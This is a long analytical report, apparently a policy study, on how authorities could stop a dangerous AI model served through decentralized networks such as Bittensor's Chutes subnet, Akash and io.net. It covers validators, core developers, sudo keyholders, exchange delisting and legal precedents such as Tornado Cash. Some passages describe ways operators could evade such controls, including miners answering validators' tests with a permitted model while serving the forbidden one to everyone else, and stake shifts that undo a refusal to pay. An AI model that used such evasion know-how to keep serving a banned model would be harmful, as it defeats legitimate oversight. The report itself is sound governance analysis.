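Delegators who disliked a validator's obedience to a shutdown order could move their stake elsewhere. Ordinary stake has no waiting period, according to Bittensor's *Staking*, and moving it between validators on one subnet involves no trade, so the delegator loses nothing on the price.

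In the five-validator example, the two that refuse hold 55% of the stake. If delegators moved five percentage points of the stake from those two to the other three, validators with exactly half the stake would back the miner, and its share of pay would rise from zero to 10%. On the subnet in the taostats listing, the largest validator would have to lose about a sixth of its stake to fall to 50% of the total. If the same operator runs the two largest validators, delegators would have to move more than two-fifths of the pair's combined stake to bring the operator down to 50%.

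Some of that stake is probably on loan, which would make it easier to move. The largest validator's 3.15 million root TAO is more than half of the root network's July total, an implausible amount for one operator to have attracted directly. Validators can lend their voting weight on a particular subnet to another validator without running machines there. A lender who disagreed with the borrower's scores could redirect the weight, which takes about 24 hours by default. A few large lenders could therefore undo a refusal in about a day, without persuading thousands of small delegators. Those lenders could also be among the companies that received the order.

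Other rules would slow delegators down. Some alpha is in conviction locks, and locked alpha becomes available again on a timescale of about 130 days. Bittensor's *move-stake* also mentions a holding period for root stake that the developers can switch on. Delegators who left the subnet in protest would have to sell its alpha. That would lower the alpha's price and therefore the subnet's emissions, cutting the pay of the miners they wanted to help.

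Delegators have little financial reason to move their stake. FlowSniper found that the best validator on a typical subnet paid its delegators 12% more than the median one, and still had to urge readers to think about the choice at all. Once a majority refuses to pay a miner, delegators to validators in that majority also earn slightly more than delegators to those that still pay. Delegators who believe strongly in uncensored AI might accept the lower earnings, and they need only shift enough stake to reach the threshold. But anyone who did so openly after an order against a dangerous model might also be breaking the law.

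Delegators could move their stake to new validators. Since July, an operator can join the root network without any stake by destroying 1 TAO, about $190 at the time. Each further registration raises the price by about a quarter, after which it gradually falls again. Paying the fee is easy, but attracting delegators is harder, particularly for a newcomer whose only selling point is that it ignores governments.

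### Telling which model a miner runs

An order to stop paying miners for serving one model works only if validators know which miners serve it. Validators can't learn this from Yuma Consensus, because each miner gets a single score for all its work.

On Chutes, identifying the miners that serve a forbidden model would be fairly easy with the company's help, because it could give the other validators a list from its own records. Without those records, a validator would have to run its own tests, such as sending prompts and comparing the answers with those of a known copy of the model. But Chutes could refuse to forward the tests to its miners. On a subnet where validators contact miners directly, a miner that recognized the tests could answer them with a permitted model and serve the forbidden one to everybody else.

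Attestation helps validators detect a forbidden model only if it covers the model itself. Own Your Mind reports that Targon's miners run all their work in attested enclaves. But if the approved program can load any model the customer supplies, attestation doesn't show which one it loaded, and the privacy that reassures customers would also hide a forbidden model from validators. Validators could require programs that load one named model and check its files, but they would lose the private deployments that some customers want.

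Even a validator that identified the right miner would have to decide how much of the miner's pay to cut. Suppose a miner runs ten models on 80 GPUs and one of them is forbidden. Scoring the miner zero would also deny it pay for the nine legal models, while excluding only the forbidden work would cut its pay by about a tenth. The second option is fairer and may be enough to make the miner drop the forbidden model, because it could earn that tenth back by running a permitted model on the same GPUs.

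### Where an unpaid miner could go

If an order targets one model, miners' easiest alternative income is on the same subnet. A miner that drops the model can earn again at the next payout or soon after, depending on how quickly the subnet's scores respond. Few miners would have a reason to keep serving the model, since Chutes's revenue could replace only a small part of their emissions.

After an order against a whole subnet, its miners could try to join another that rents out GPUs or serves models, such as Targon, but they would need suitable hardware and one of its limited places. If the forbidden model moved with them, the authority would also have to reach validators holding a majority of the stake there. Large operators such as Kraken and Yuma probably validate both subnets, but stake is distributed differently on each, so a group that controls one may hold only a minority on the other.

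Miners could also leave Bittensor for Akash or io.net, where subnet validators could not vote to stop their pay. Data centres could rent their GPUs to other customers, many of whom would not want to run the forbidden model.

Root validators have another, weaker way to hurt a subnet. Since the July upgrade, subnets' dividends to root stakers have accumulated in funds that the validators manage. According to the later guide, also titled Bittensor's *Root Reborn*, a validator can now sell one subnet's alpha from its fund and buy another's, within limits on price and concentration. Large validators could agree to sell a subnet's alpha, which would lower its price and eventually its emissions. This would take longer than scoring miners zero, and buyers who thought the alpha was cheap could reverse the effect.

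### How long a refusal to pay would hold

Once validators agreed, their refusal could end a miner's income within two hours, provided the subnet's own scoring software didn't average results over a longer period. In the September listing, the eight largest validators had each updated their scores within about 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. Payouts come every 72 minutes, and although validators' bonds adjust gradually, a miner's share of pay does not. Finding the right companies and persuading them to act would take longer, probably days if they went to court.

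When validators stop paying a miner, inference stops only once the miner reacts. If they stopped paying for a single model on Chutes, most miners would probably switch to another within a day or two to keep their income. If the forbidden model accounted for 5 billion of the subnet's 50 billion text tokens a day, this would stop at most those 5 billion. Cutting off pay to every miner on the subnet should empty it faster than halting the chain would, because the miners could still earn on other subnets and would have less reason to wait.

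Validators can score a new miner zero as easily as an old one, so open entry for miners does not weaken this lever. Open entry for validators and the free movement of stake do weaken it. If the refusing validators held 55% of stake and delegators moved one percentage point a day to other validators, the miner would be earning again on the fifth day. If the refusing validators owned most of their stake themselves, or their delegators took no interest, the refusal could last as long as those validators obeyed the order.

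Pressure on validators is most useful where the company behind a subnet ignores an order but the subnet's largest validators do not. If the company obeys, nobody needs to persuade the validators. An authority could also bypass both and go to the people with the sudo key, who can switch off a subnet's emissions. Covenant AI complained of this kind of power when it left Bittensor.

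## Pressure on core developers and foundations

The companies, chain validators and subnet validators in these networks all run software that other people wrote, so a government might direct its order at the developers. Developers can't recall software that strangers have already installed, but they can publish a new version, withdraw an old one or stop work. The effect depends mainly on whether the network's machines update automatically.

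### Who the developers are

Bittensor has no main company. According to Blockworks, the Rao Foundation develops the core protocol and blockchain, while the Opentensor Foundation handles events, official announcements and developer programmes. In February 2026, Steeves resigned as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive, and his co-founder Ala Shaabana also gave up his executive role there. Shaabana has co-founded a company, Crucible Labs. Steeves is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation and the only officer it has named. The Opentensor Foundation has not said who leads it.

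The resignations did not change control of the sudo key, whose three holders are still Opentensor employees. An authority that wanted new rules for the blockchain would probably need programmers at one foundation to write them and keyholders at the other to approve them.

A third organisation, Latent 11, joined them in April 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), the Opentensor Foundation transferred nine code repositories (online folders of source code) to the new entity on 2 April. These included the SDK, a library for building on Bittensor, and btcli, the command-line tool. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, concluded that one new organisation now controlled Bittensor's only client software.

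That conclusion goes too far. The SDK and btcli let people's computers talk to the chain, but Subtensor, the program that runs the chain, was on the Rao Foundation's own GitHub page in July. Bittensor has since combined the SDK and btcli in a new package, so the transfer may matter less than it did in April.

Chutes has its own development team, which Jon Durbin described as a group of independent corporations, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. He said the team's funds are in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that pays staking rewards to team members. An order to one of these corporations might not bind the others, but whichever one holds the server accounts could still close the gateway.

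A court's power usually stops at a border, so it matters where each organisation is registered. Blockworks' team list does not give a country for either Bittensor foundation. Overclock Labs, which wrote Akash's software, started in California, and io.net started in New York, so American courts could probably reach both.

| Organisation | Role | What an order could ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rao Foundation | Writes Bittensor's blockchain software and runs the chain validators | Write new rules for the chain, or stop fixing it |
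| Opentensor Foundation | Employs the sudo keyholders | Approve or refuse new rules |
| Latent 11 | Received the SDK and btcli in April 2026 | Change or withdraw the tools |
| Chutes's corporations | Write and run the service on subnet 64 | Change the software or close the service |
| Overclock Labs | Writes Akash's software | Publish or withhold new versions |
| io.net | Writes and runs its own platform | Close the service |

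Ordering io.net's developers to shut the network down amounts to closing its gateway, and the same is largely true of Chutes. Pressure on developers differs from the other ways to force a shutdown mainly on Bittensor's blockchain and on Akash.

### How a new version reaches the network

Bittensor stores the rules of its chain as a program on the chain itself. When two keyholders approve a replacement, all the chain validators switch to it at the same block without installing anything. Unchained (2026) reports that whistleblowers on the site Tao Papers claim the other two keyholders approved Steeves's upgrades within minutes and without public discussion. If so, most of the time between an order and a new rule would go into writing and testing the code.

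An authority could order one subnet's emissions stopped with a command that already exists. New code would allow more selective orders, such as refusing to pay wallets on a list or accepting new miners only with proof of identity. The identity requirement would end open entry for paid miners on every subnet with a single upgrade. Unregistered miners could still answer prompts, but they would receive no emissions unless a fork succeeded.

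Users of the SDK and btcli have to install new versions themselves. Bittensor's *v431 upgrade* tells them to uninstall the old packages before they install version 11, which drops about 165 functions that older scripts relied on, according to Bittensor's *Migrating from v9/v10*. A miner who objected to a change could keep the old version for as long as the chain accepted its messages. Developers who controlled both the tools and the chain could break old scripts by changing the message format.

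Akash gives its developers less power than Bittensor does, because its roughly 100 chain validators each install new software themselves. If Overclock Labs published a version that blocked certain leases, validators with enough stake could refuse it and keep the old rules. Akash does depend on its developers for the planned move to Solana. If an order stopped their work halfway, the marketplace would probably stay on the old chain, where existing leases would keep running.

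### What the licence leaves to others

The Opentensor Foundation and Yuma Rao, who wrote Bittensor's original white paper under that pseudonym, hold the copyright to the code and publish it under the MIT licence. The licence, reproduced in Opentensor Foundation's *bittensor cli*, lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and distribute the software free of charge, and has no clause that allows the owners to cancel it. They could put future versions under stricter terms, but people could keep using and changing the versions they already have.

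If GitHub removed Subtensor, somebody could probably upload a copy within hours. GitHub listed 319 forks, or copies, in July 2026. Most are probably snapshots that programmers took for their own use, and none is a running network unless somebody sets one up. The Rao Foundation also keeps a copy of the Polkadot SDK, a toolkit that includes Substrate and is made by the company Parity, so Bittensor's developers would still have the code if Parity withdrew it.

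The licence does not give anyone control of the running systems. Someone who copied Subtensor or Chutes's public code would still lack the keys, passphrases and customer accounts. The people who understand the code are also hard to replace quickly, especially if they have been ordered not to help.

Ethereum reduces this last problem by having at least five teams write separate, compatible versions of its software. If one team stopped, operators could switch to another team's version. BlockEden.xyz compares Bittensor with Sui, a blockchain that relies on one company, Mysten Labs. The comparison fits because one team writes Subtensor. An authority would have to stop at least five teams on Ethereum to have the effect it could get by stopping one on Bittensor.

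### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor on 9 April 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when a subnet's developers suddenly stop, though no government ordered it. Covenant ran three subnets: Templar (subnet 3), which trained models; Basilica (39), which supplied computing power; and Grail (81), which refined trained models. More than 70 contributors had helped it train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections.

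The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, taking away Covenant's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company during disputes.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his alpha in the three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. He said the sales had affected emissions as anyone's would and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the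 claim that he controls the three keyholders.

Steeves's denial and Dare's accusation could both be partly true. Steeves alone cannot use the command that switches off a subnet's emissions, because it requires signatures from two keyholders. Dare's larger claim is that Steeves can get those signatures whenever he wants.

The chain's public records could show which of them is right about the emissions. At the time, a subnet's share of emissions depended on an average of its net inflows over about 87 days, according to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026). One ordinary day of selling would change that average by only a percent or two, so a sudden drop to zero would suggest an administrative command, while a gradual decline would support Steeves's explanation.

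Prices fell immediately after Covenant's announcement. The Block reported that TAO fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285. Gaspar, who works at the crypto brokerage FalconX and discloses a financial interest in Bittensor's popularity, put the fall at 24% within hours, and BlockEden.xyz put it at 25% to 27% during the day. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) gives 18%, but the prices it cites, $337 and $262, imply 22%. The three subnets' tokens fell further. Gaspar says they fell by up to 40% almost instantly, and MyToken, a crypto market site, reports falls of 57% to 68% within hours.

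Dare contributed to those price falls by selling tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. A government order might not cause such a sale, so the price could fall less after an order. It could also fall more if holders expected further orders.

### What became of the three subnets

Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 himself, and it was running again four days after the announcement, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026). The new version, Teutonic, is a contest. Miners train modified copies of the best model so far, and validators compare each copy with that model on the same text. A copy that predicts the text better becomes the new leader, and the miner who trained it receives all the miners' pay until another copy beats it. At the time of TAO Daily's report, validators had made 372 comparisons and the leader had changed 11 times.

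Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a later, longer contest that ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August, with 2,163 comparisons (about 31 a day) and 203 changes of leader. These totals don't show how many miners took part, since one miner could enter many times. The contest produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model, published under an open licence. The model averaged 62.3% on 11 standard tests, against 57.6% for Covenant's much larger one, but nobody has independently reproduced the results.

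Subnet 3 therefore attracted work for at least four months after its developers left, but it fell short of Steeves's plans. In April he had promised a 30-billion-parameter model within a month and eventually one with a trillion parameters. Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves asked people not to buy the subnet's tokens because Dare could drain the money from the pool. Steeves said the departed team would keep receiving the owner's pay until a new voting system reclaimed all three subnets, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*.

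The reports from that spring on Basilica and Grail mostly describe intentions. Steeves wanted to find developers who had worked for Covenant and move stake to their keys, according to TAO Daily's *I'm Not Upset or Afraid*. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, said miners were working to revive the subnets. Basilica would have been the better test for inference because its customers rented machines, and how long they had to wait to rent again would be better evidence about Chutes than a training contest is.

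Money came back before the subnets' ownership was settled. Gaspar found that the 5,000 largest TAO holders cut the average share of their holdings in subnets from about 40% to 37% after the exit, then raised it to about 39% by early May. BlockEden.xyz says the exit hardly affected Bittensor's revenue, but its figure is for the first quarter, which ended nine days before Covenant left.

The revival of subnet 3 is evidence that a subnet can survive the loss of its developers, but Steeves, who revived it, had written its original mechanism and leads development of the whole network. If an order had stopped him from working, someone else would have had to rebuild it. Others were also free to continue Dare's work after he left, whereas a volunteer who rebuilt a service after a government banned it might be breaking the law.

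The task was also easier than replacing Chutes's developers would be. Teutonic needed only miners willing to train models and a way to compare those models, with no gateway or billing to rebuild. Dendrite Holdings lists four authors for Teutonic, while Chutes has eleven core contributors.

### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Developers who fear prosecution may stop work before a court orders them to. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, whose inflows fell by about two-thirds in the month after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

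In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, but the court held that these programs were not property because nobody could own them, alter them or keep others from using them. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the programs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, about 31 months after imposing them.

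The ruling probably wouldn't help Bittensor much today, because two keyholders can change the chain's rules whenever they agree. Bittensor would come closer to the court's description if Steeves carried out his plan to throw away the keys. Even then, particular companies would still run Chutes and could switch it off.

### Roman Storm and the people who maintain software

US prosecutors also charged two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate US sanctions law (Blockworks, *Tornado Cash developer found guilty on 1 count in partial verdict*, 2025). Semenov had not been tried, and the FBI was looking for him.

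Roman Storm faces up to five years in prison on the one count on which a jury convicted him, according to Protos' *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts*. The Justice Department has asked to retry him on the other two in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

At a hearing in April, Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's request for acquittal on all counts but did not rule on it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026) summarizes the arguments. Storm's lawyers said that updating and maintaining a lawful service did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who used it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, which lobbies for the Solana industry, objected that under the government's theory a lawful tool could become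 illegal once enough criminals used it.

The argument matters for developers who keep maintaining their software, such as the Rao Foundation's programmers. If the prosecutors' view prevails, fixing bugs in software that the developer knows criminals use could become evidence of conspiracy. If Storm's view prevails, maintenance would be legally safer, though he might still be liable for running a business. The jury's verdict does not settle whether publishing code alone can be a crime, because prosecutors presented Storm as someone who ran a service and made money from it.

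Prosecutions are too slow for an emergency. Storm's verdict came two years after the charges, and the case was still open eight months later. The threat of prosecution works sooner, because a programmer who reads about Storm may drop a project without receiving a letter from the authorities. But an authority can't predict who will be deterred, and the developers most committed to uncensored AI are likely to be the last to stop.

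### Ooki DAO and the people who vote

Another American case concerned the token holders who controlled Ooki, a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders' company transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose token holders decide by vote. One founder had suggested that the transfer would make the service safe from enforcement.

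The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, rejected that idea in September 2022. The founders paid $250,000 to settle, and the agency sued the DAO. A judge let the agency deliver the court papers through the help chat on Ooki's website and a post in its online forum. No one defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $643,000 and close the website.

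The CFTC argued that Ooki DAO token holders who voted were members of the group and shared responsibility for what it did. The case ended in a default judgment, which tested that argument less than a contested trial would have. Even so, Ooki's founders gained nothing legally by handing control to voters and remaining among them.

Bittensor's token holders have no vote on the chain's rules, so the same reasoning would apply to the keyholders instead. If a court also treated reviewers in the planned system like Ooki's voters, an authority could hold them responsible for approving a change, and perhaps for blocking one that a government had demanded. Some owners of large subnets might then decline to join the review panel.

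These American cases involve financial law, whereas an emergency order against an AI model might rest on export controls, as the June order to Anthropic did, or on a law that does not exist yet. Still, the cases separate activities that people often group together as "developing" a network.

| Activity | Legal position in the cases | Who does it on these networks |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing code and then leaving | No conviction for this alone in either case; sanctions on unchangeable programs failed | Former contributors |
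| Updating and maintaining code | In dispute in Storm's case | Rao Foundation, Latent 11, Overclock Labs |
| Voting on or approving changes | Ooki's voters held responsible, by default judgment | Bittensor's keyholders; later, perhaps, its review panel |
| Running a paid service | Storm convicted on the business charge | Chutes and io.net |

### When nobody maintains the software

An order to developers can produce quite different results depending on what it tells them to do.

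| Action under an order | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chain's rules, with two keyholders' approval | Minutes once the code is ready | Pay and registration on all of Bittensor or one subnet; inference falls as miners leave | Until keyholders reverse it or a fork succeeds |
| Publish changed tools | Days to months | Only people who install them | Until somebody publishes an alternative |
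| Withdraw the software from download sites | Minutes | New installations | Probably hours or days |
| Stop maintaining the software | Weeks or months | Almost none at first | Until a new team takes over |

If every Subtensor developer stopped work, the chain could still pay miners the next day and Chutes could still answer prompts. At the working figure of 50 billion text tokens a day, Chutes would serve about 500 billion over the next ten days, roughly the same as if the developers had kept working.

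If an order stopped maintenance of Chutes, the service could keep running the models it already had, but it would later have trouble adding new ones. New models often need new versions of the programs that run them, and new GPUs need new drivers. Chutes would also have to update its attestation checks if researchers found a flaw in the chips' secure enclaves. Such an order would thus do more to keep future models off the network than to remove the dangerous one that prompted it.

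Anyone can join as a miner, but new miners don't replace lost developers, because they add machines that run the same ageing software as everyone else's. The network needs a few skilled programmers with permission to change the running system. An outsider can write a repair for Subtensor, but two keyholders have to approve it before it takes effect. On Akash, the validators could install an outsider's repair themselves, so Akash's software could more easily outlast Overclock Labs.

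Outsiders have a reason to take over a subnet because its owner receives 18% of the subnet's alpha. At the alpha and TAO prices used earlier for Targon, that is worth about $25,000 a day, though selling the alpha would lower its price. Under the conviction system, as BlockEden.xyz described it in April, ownership would go every 30 days to the participant with the highest score from locked alpha. With enough support from holders, a new team could therefore take over an abandoned subnet and its income in about a month.

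On subnet 64, a new owner would still have to build its own gateway, and an authority could send that owner the same order once it was identifiable and had a bank account.

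## Delisting the token and cutting operators' pay

A government that could not reach Bittensor's developers or validators might still reach the exchanges where miners sell their tokens. Large exchanges are licensed companies that already carry out court orders, so they would be easy to instruct. If exchanges stopped trading TAO, Bittensor's token, its price would probably fall, miners would earn fewer dollars, and some would move their GPUs to other work. A delisting would stop inference only if operators left because of the lower pay.

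### From emissions to a bank account

A Bittensor miner has to make two sales before the pay can cover an electricity bill.

| Step | Where it happens | Who could receive an order |
|---|---|---|
| The chain credits alpha to the miner | Bittensor's chain | Rao Foundation; sudo keyholders |
| The miner swaps alpha for TAO | The subnet's pool, on the same chain | Rao Foundation; sudo keyholders |
| The miner sells TAO for dollars | An exchange | The exchange |
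| The exchange pays out the dollars | The banking system | The exchange; the miner's bank |

Exchanges matter when miners want to sell TAO for dollars, which several large exchanges now let them do. An exchange can't prevent the earlier swap from alpha to TAO. Coinbase lists TAO under an "experimental" label that warns customers about volatile or little-tested assets, according to Bitcoinist's *Coinbase Adds Bittensor As Decentralized AI Tokens Keep Their Market Pull*. Kraken trades it against the main national currencies, according to *Kraken lists Bittensor TAO to expand access to decentralized AI trading*. Kraken is also the second-largest validator on the root network by stake, Gaspar notes, so it could both score miners and refuse to buy what they earn.

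Upbit, South Korea's largest exchange, opened trading in TAO on 16 February 2026 against the won, bitcoin and the dollar stablecoin USDT. According to Coinspeaker's *비트텐서 TAO 코인, 업비트 상장 효과에 200달러 돌파 시도*, the price jumped from the mid-$180s to $207, a gain of about 12%, then settled near $190, about 3% above where it started. If losing an exchange has roughly the opposite effect of gaining one, a single delisting would hardly change miners' pay.

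Traders also bet on TAO through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell it later at a fixed price. Outstanding contracts on Binance and other exchanges were worth about $400 million in late October, according to CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca*. A miner can use futures to lock in a price but still needs somewhere to sell the TAO itself.

A delisting would hurt Akash's providers less, because tenants pay them. Akash still needs a market where somebody sells AKT, because its software buys the token with tenants' dollars, but its daily fees are small. io.net's operators fall in between, because the company has paid them partly in its own token, IO.

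### Funds and companies that hold TAO

Grayscale's Bittensor trust holds TAO for investors who want exposure to its price without handling the token. The trust's shares trade on OTCQX, a market for securities not listed on a major stock exchange, and Grayscale plans to move them to NYSE Arca. On 23 October a share cost $5.92 and the TAO behind it was worth $4.85, according to EconoTimes' *Grayscale Amends Bittensor Trust Filing for Planned NYSE Arca Listing* (2026). BitGo and Coinbase hold the trust's tokens as custodians.

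The other regulated investors include TAO Synergies on Nasdaq, xTAO in Canada and the Safello fund in Paris. An order freezing their tokens would keep those tokens off the market, which might support the price. Forcing these investors to sell would push the price down, but it would also hurt shareholders who have nothing to do with inference.

Miners depend more on new buyers than on existing holders. *Bittensor and TAO*, an analysis of the token's economics, puts miners' share of emissions at about $132 million a year at a TAO price of $246, or about $360,000 a day. If miners sold all of it, somebody would have to buy that much TAO every day. A fund planned for listing on NYSE Arca could become a regular buyer, because trading firms would buy TAO to create new shares whenever the shares cost more than the tokens behind them. The listing would therefore make the price depend more on companies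 that a government can instruct.

### How much of miners' pay comes from customers

If customers covered all of a miner's costs, the token's price would matter much less. For Chutes, published estimates of the share customers cover range from a few percent to nearly all, partly because the estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Revenue | Compared with | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
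| Jon Durbin, October 2025 | About $6 million a year | Miners' emissions | Approaching 100% |
| Pine Analytics, March 2026 | $1.3–2.4 million a year | All emissions to the subnet, $52–60 million a year | 2–5% |
| Chutes's Novelty Search presentation | $1.36 million in 90 days | Daily costs | 30–40% |
| Durbin, after Covenant's exit in April 2026 | Peaks above $20,000 a day | Operating costs | About two-thirds |

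The October claim appears in TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth*, and the two-thirds figure in its *Bittensor’s Biggest Subnet Speaks Out*. Both articles summarize what Durbin said. Chutes's own posts give revenue per GPU and per text token but not a share of costs, so the two-thirds figure comes only from one second-hand account.

Pine Analytics, a crypto research firm, got its low figure by counting all the TAO that the chain assigns to the subnet. TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* objects that emissions don't flow straight to participants. The objection is fair, because miners are paid in alpha and receive only 41% of it. If all the alpha emitted is worth about as much as the TAO, the miners' part of Pine's $52 million is about $21 million a year. Chutes's $1.36 million a quarter comes to about $5.5 million a year, or 26% of that, close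 to the company's own 30–40%.

The estimates of revenue still differ by a factor of two or more. Pine tried to count outside customers, whereas Chutes's total includes revenue from other Bittensor subnets. The TAO Daily reports that one of these subnets, Affine, supplies about 10% of that total. Those subnets earn emissions too, so a fall in TAO's price would also shrink the budgets of some of Chutes's customers.

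Gaspar lists Chutes among the subnets that spend all or most of their revenue on buying back their own alpha. A customer pays by card, Chutes uses the money to buy alpha, and the higher alpha price raises the value of what miners earn. So even the part of miners' pay that comes from customers reaches them through the token. If exchanges stopped trading TAO, Chutes would have trouble buying it and miners would have trouble selling it. The simplest solution would be for Chutes to buy directly from its miners or pay them in stablecoins.

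Bittensor as a whole depends on its token much more than Chutes does. *Bittensor and TAO* puts outside revenue across all subnets at $3–15 million a year, and Gaspar cites an estimate of more than $17 million. That equals roughly 2% to 13% of the $132 million in miners' emissions. A collapse in TAO's price would therefore hit the smaller subnets harder than Chutes, which serves the most inference.

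### If the token halves or becomes worthless

Suppose it costs 100 a day to run Chutes's machines, customers pay 67, and emissions supply the other 33. Suppose also that Chutes can get the 67 to its miners without an exchange.

| Token price | Emissions | Shortfall | Rise in customers' prices that closes it | Cut in costs, if no revenue is lost | Cut in machines, if revenue falls with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
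| Unchanged | 33 | 0 | None | None | None |
| Halved | 16.5 | 16.5 | 25% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Zero | 0 | 33 | 49% | 33% | No cut is enough |

If Chutes can remove machines that earn nothing, it only has to cut costs by the amount of its shortfall. If all machines in a fleet of 100 earn the same, removing one saves 1% of costs but also loses 1% of customer revenue. The chain still pays out the same number of tokens, so each remaining machine receives a larger share. At half the token price, 50 machines would cost 50, earn 33.5 from customers and receive 16.5 in emissions, so the fleet would break even. At a token price of zero, every machine loses money and only higher customer prices help.

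The result depends heavily on the two-thirds figure. If customers covered only 35 of the 100, as Chutes's presentation implies, Chutes would have to raise prices by 186% to make up for a worthless token. Customers could refuse to pay that, since the same open-weight models are available elsewhere. Own Your Mind cites Pine's estimate that Chutes would need $1.41 per million text tokens to break even without emissions, while Together.ai, a competitor of Chutes, charged $0.88 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These prices date from the spring, and rising GPU rents have since put pressure on competitors as well.

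Chutes has already made cuts as deep as those in the table. In March, it reported that revenue had fallen by a quarter over six weeks, while revenue per GPU had risen from $4.05 to $5.89. Together, these figures suggest that the number of active GPUs fell by almost half (0.75 / 1.45 ≈ 0.52). However, those cuts removed free users, and by June the company had also dropped little-used models and idle machines. Another large cut would be more likely to drive away paying customers.

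### Whether operators leave when their pay falls

In principle, the dollar value of a subnet's emissions limits how many machines it can support. Blockworks explains that the chain creates a fixed amount of alpha for miners each day, so a subnet can add machines only if its token rises in dollar terms. On Targon, miners share 2,952 alpha a day, worth about $42,000 at August's alpha price and late October's TAO price. At a rent of $2.31 an hour per GPU, this would pay for about 760 GPUs, or about 380 if the alpha price halved.

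When some miners leave, those who stay divide the same alpha among fewer machines, which limits further departures. If the price halves and half the machines go, each remaining machine earns as many dollars as before, and nobody else has a reason to leave. Adding participants would not raise total pay either. Null Consensus, the planned change to how the chain pays participants, would raise a subnet's limit from 256 participants to 2,500, according to CoinGape, but they would still share the same alpha.

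GPU rents affect the number of machines as much as token prices do. The rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour to $4.95 in six weeks of spring 2026, according to the venture investor Tunguz. At the higher rent, Targon's emissions would pay for only about 350 GPUs, a slightly larger drop than if the token's price had halved.

Chutes's shrinking fleet is poor evidence that operators react to the token's price. Its active GPUs fell by almost half between early February and 20 March, when TAO was rising from around $185 to as much as $345. Durbin blames scarce and expensive GPUs. According to The TAO Daily, he said that Chutes had once obtained H200s, an older Nvidia chip, for about $0.77 an hour through emissions, and that this market has largely disappeared. The alpha price may have moved differently from TAO's, but the fleet shrank before Covenant's exit in April, so April's fall in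 price cannot explain the decline.

The halving of TAO's emissions in December 2025 isn't a good test either. AMBCrypto reports Pine's warning that after another halving Chutes would have to roughly double its prices, lose miners or accept a wider gap between subsidy and revenue. Gaspar's explanation suggests a smaller immediate effect. A TAO halving reduces what the chain adds to the pools, but miners receive as much alpha as before. The pools then grow more slowly, so a large sale moves the price further than it otherwise would.

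Alpha has separate halvings, which do cut miners' pay in half. Each subnet's first halving comes after it has issued 10.5 million alpha, and Gaspar expects the oldest subnets to reach that point as early as 2027. Counting the machines on one of those subnets in the weeks before and after the halving would show how miners respond to suddenly losing half their emissions.

TAO's fall between March and July 2026 is more informative. The price dropped 45%, from about $345 to about $190, and Chutes was still operating. Agar reported that Chutes announced in late July that its revenue per trillion text tokens had reached a record $340,000. Its traffic may have shrunk over those months, but its continued operation suggests that a delisting would have to push the price down much further to stop it, at least while customers keep paying.

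Bitcoin mining provides better evidence, since its machines do little except earn tokens. *Bitcoin and Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Papp, Almond and Zhang, 2023) uses daily changes in the Bitcoin price to measure how carbon emissions responded at an 86-megawatt coal plant that mined Bitcoin on site. A 1% change in the price moved emissions by about 0.7% in the short run and by 0.33% to 0.40% in the longer run. If GPU operators reacted in the same way, halving the token's price would cut their activity by about 38% at first and by 20% to 24% later.

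The evidence from one power plant may not apply to GPU owners. They may leave faster, because a GPU can serve another customer the next day, whereas a Bitcoin mining machine is nearly useless for anything else. But longer rental commitments have become standard, and a miner who has already paid for three months of GPUs gains nothing by switching them off. That miner would look for better-paying work for the machines and otherwise keep serving Chutes.

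Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about 8% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain*. The article lists lower income per machine, the timing of hardware purchases and a shift to AI work as likely causes. Before then, newer machines had more than replaced those that left, because new operators can join as freely as existing ones can leave.

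Many Bittensor miners may have little reason to react to prices. Gaspar found that on 16 April, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' pay. Anyone still running machines there probably has other income or works for the subnet's owner.

### What delisting did to Monero

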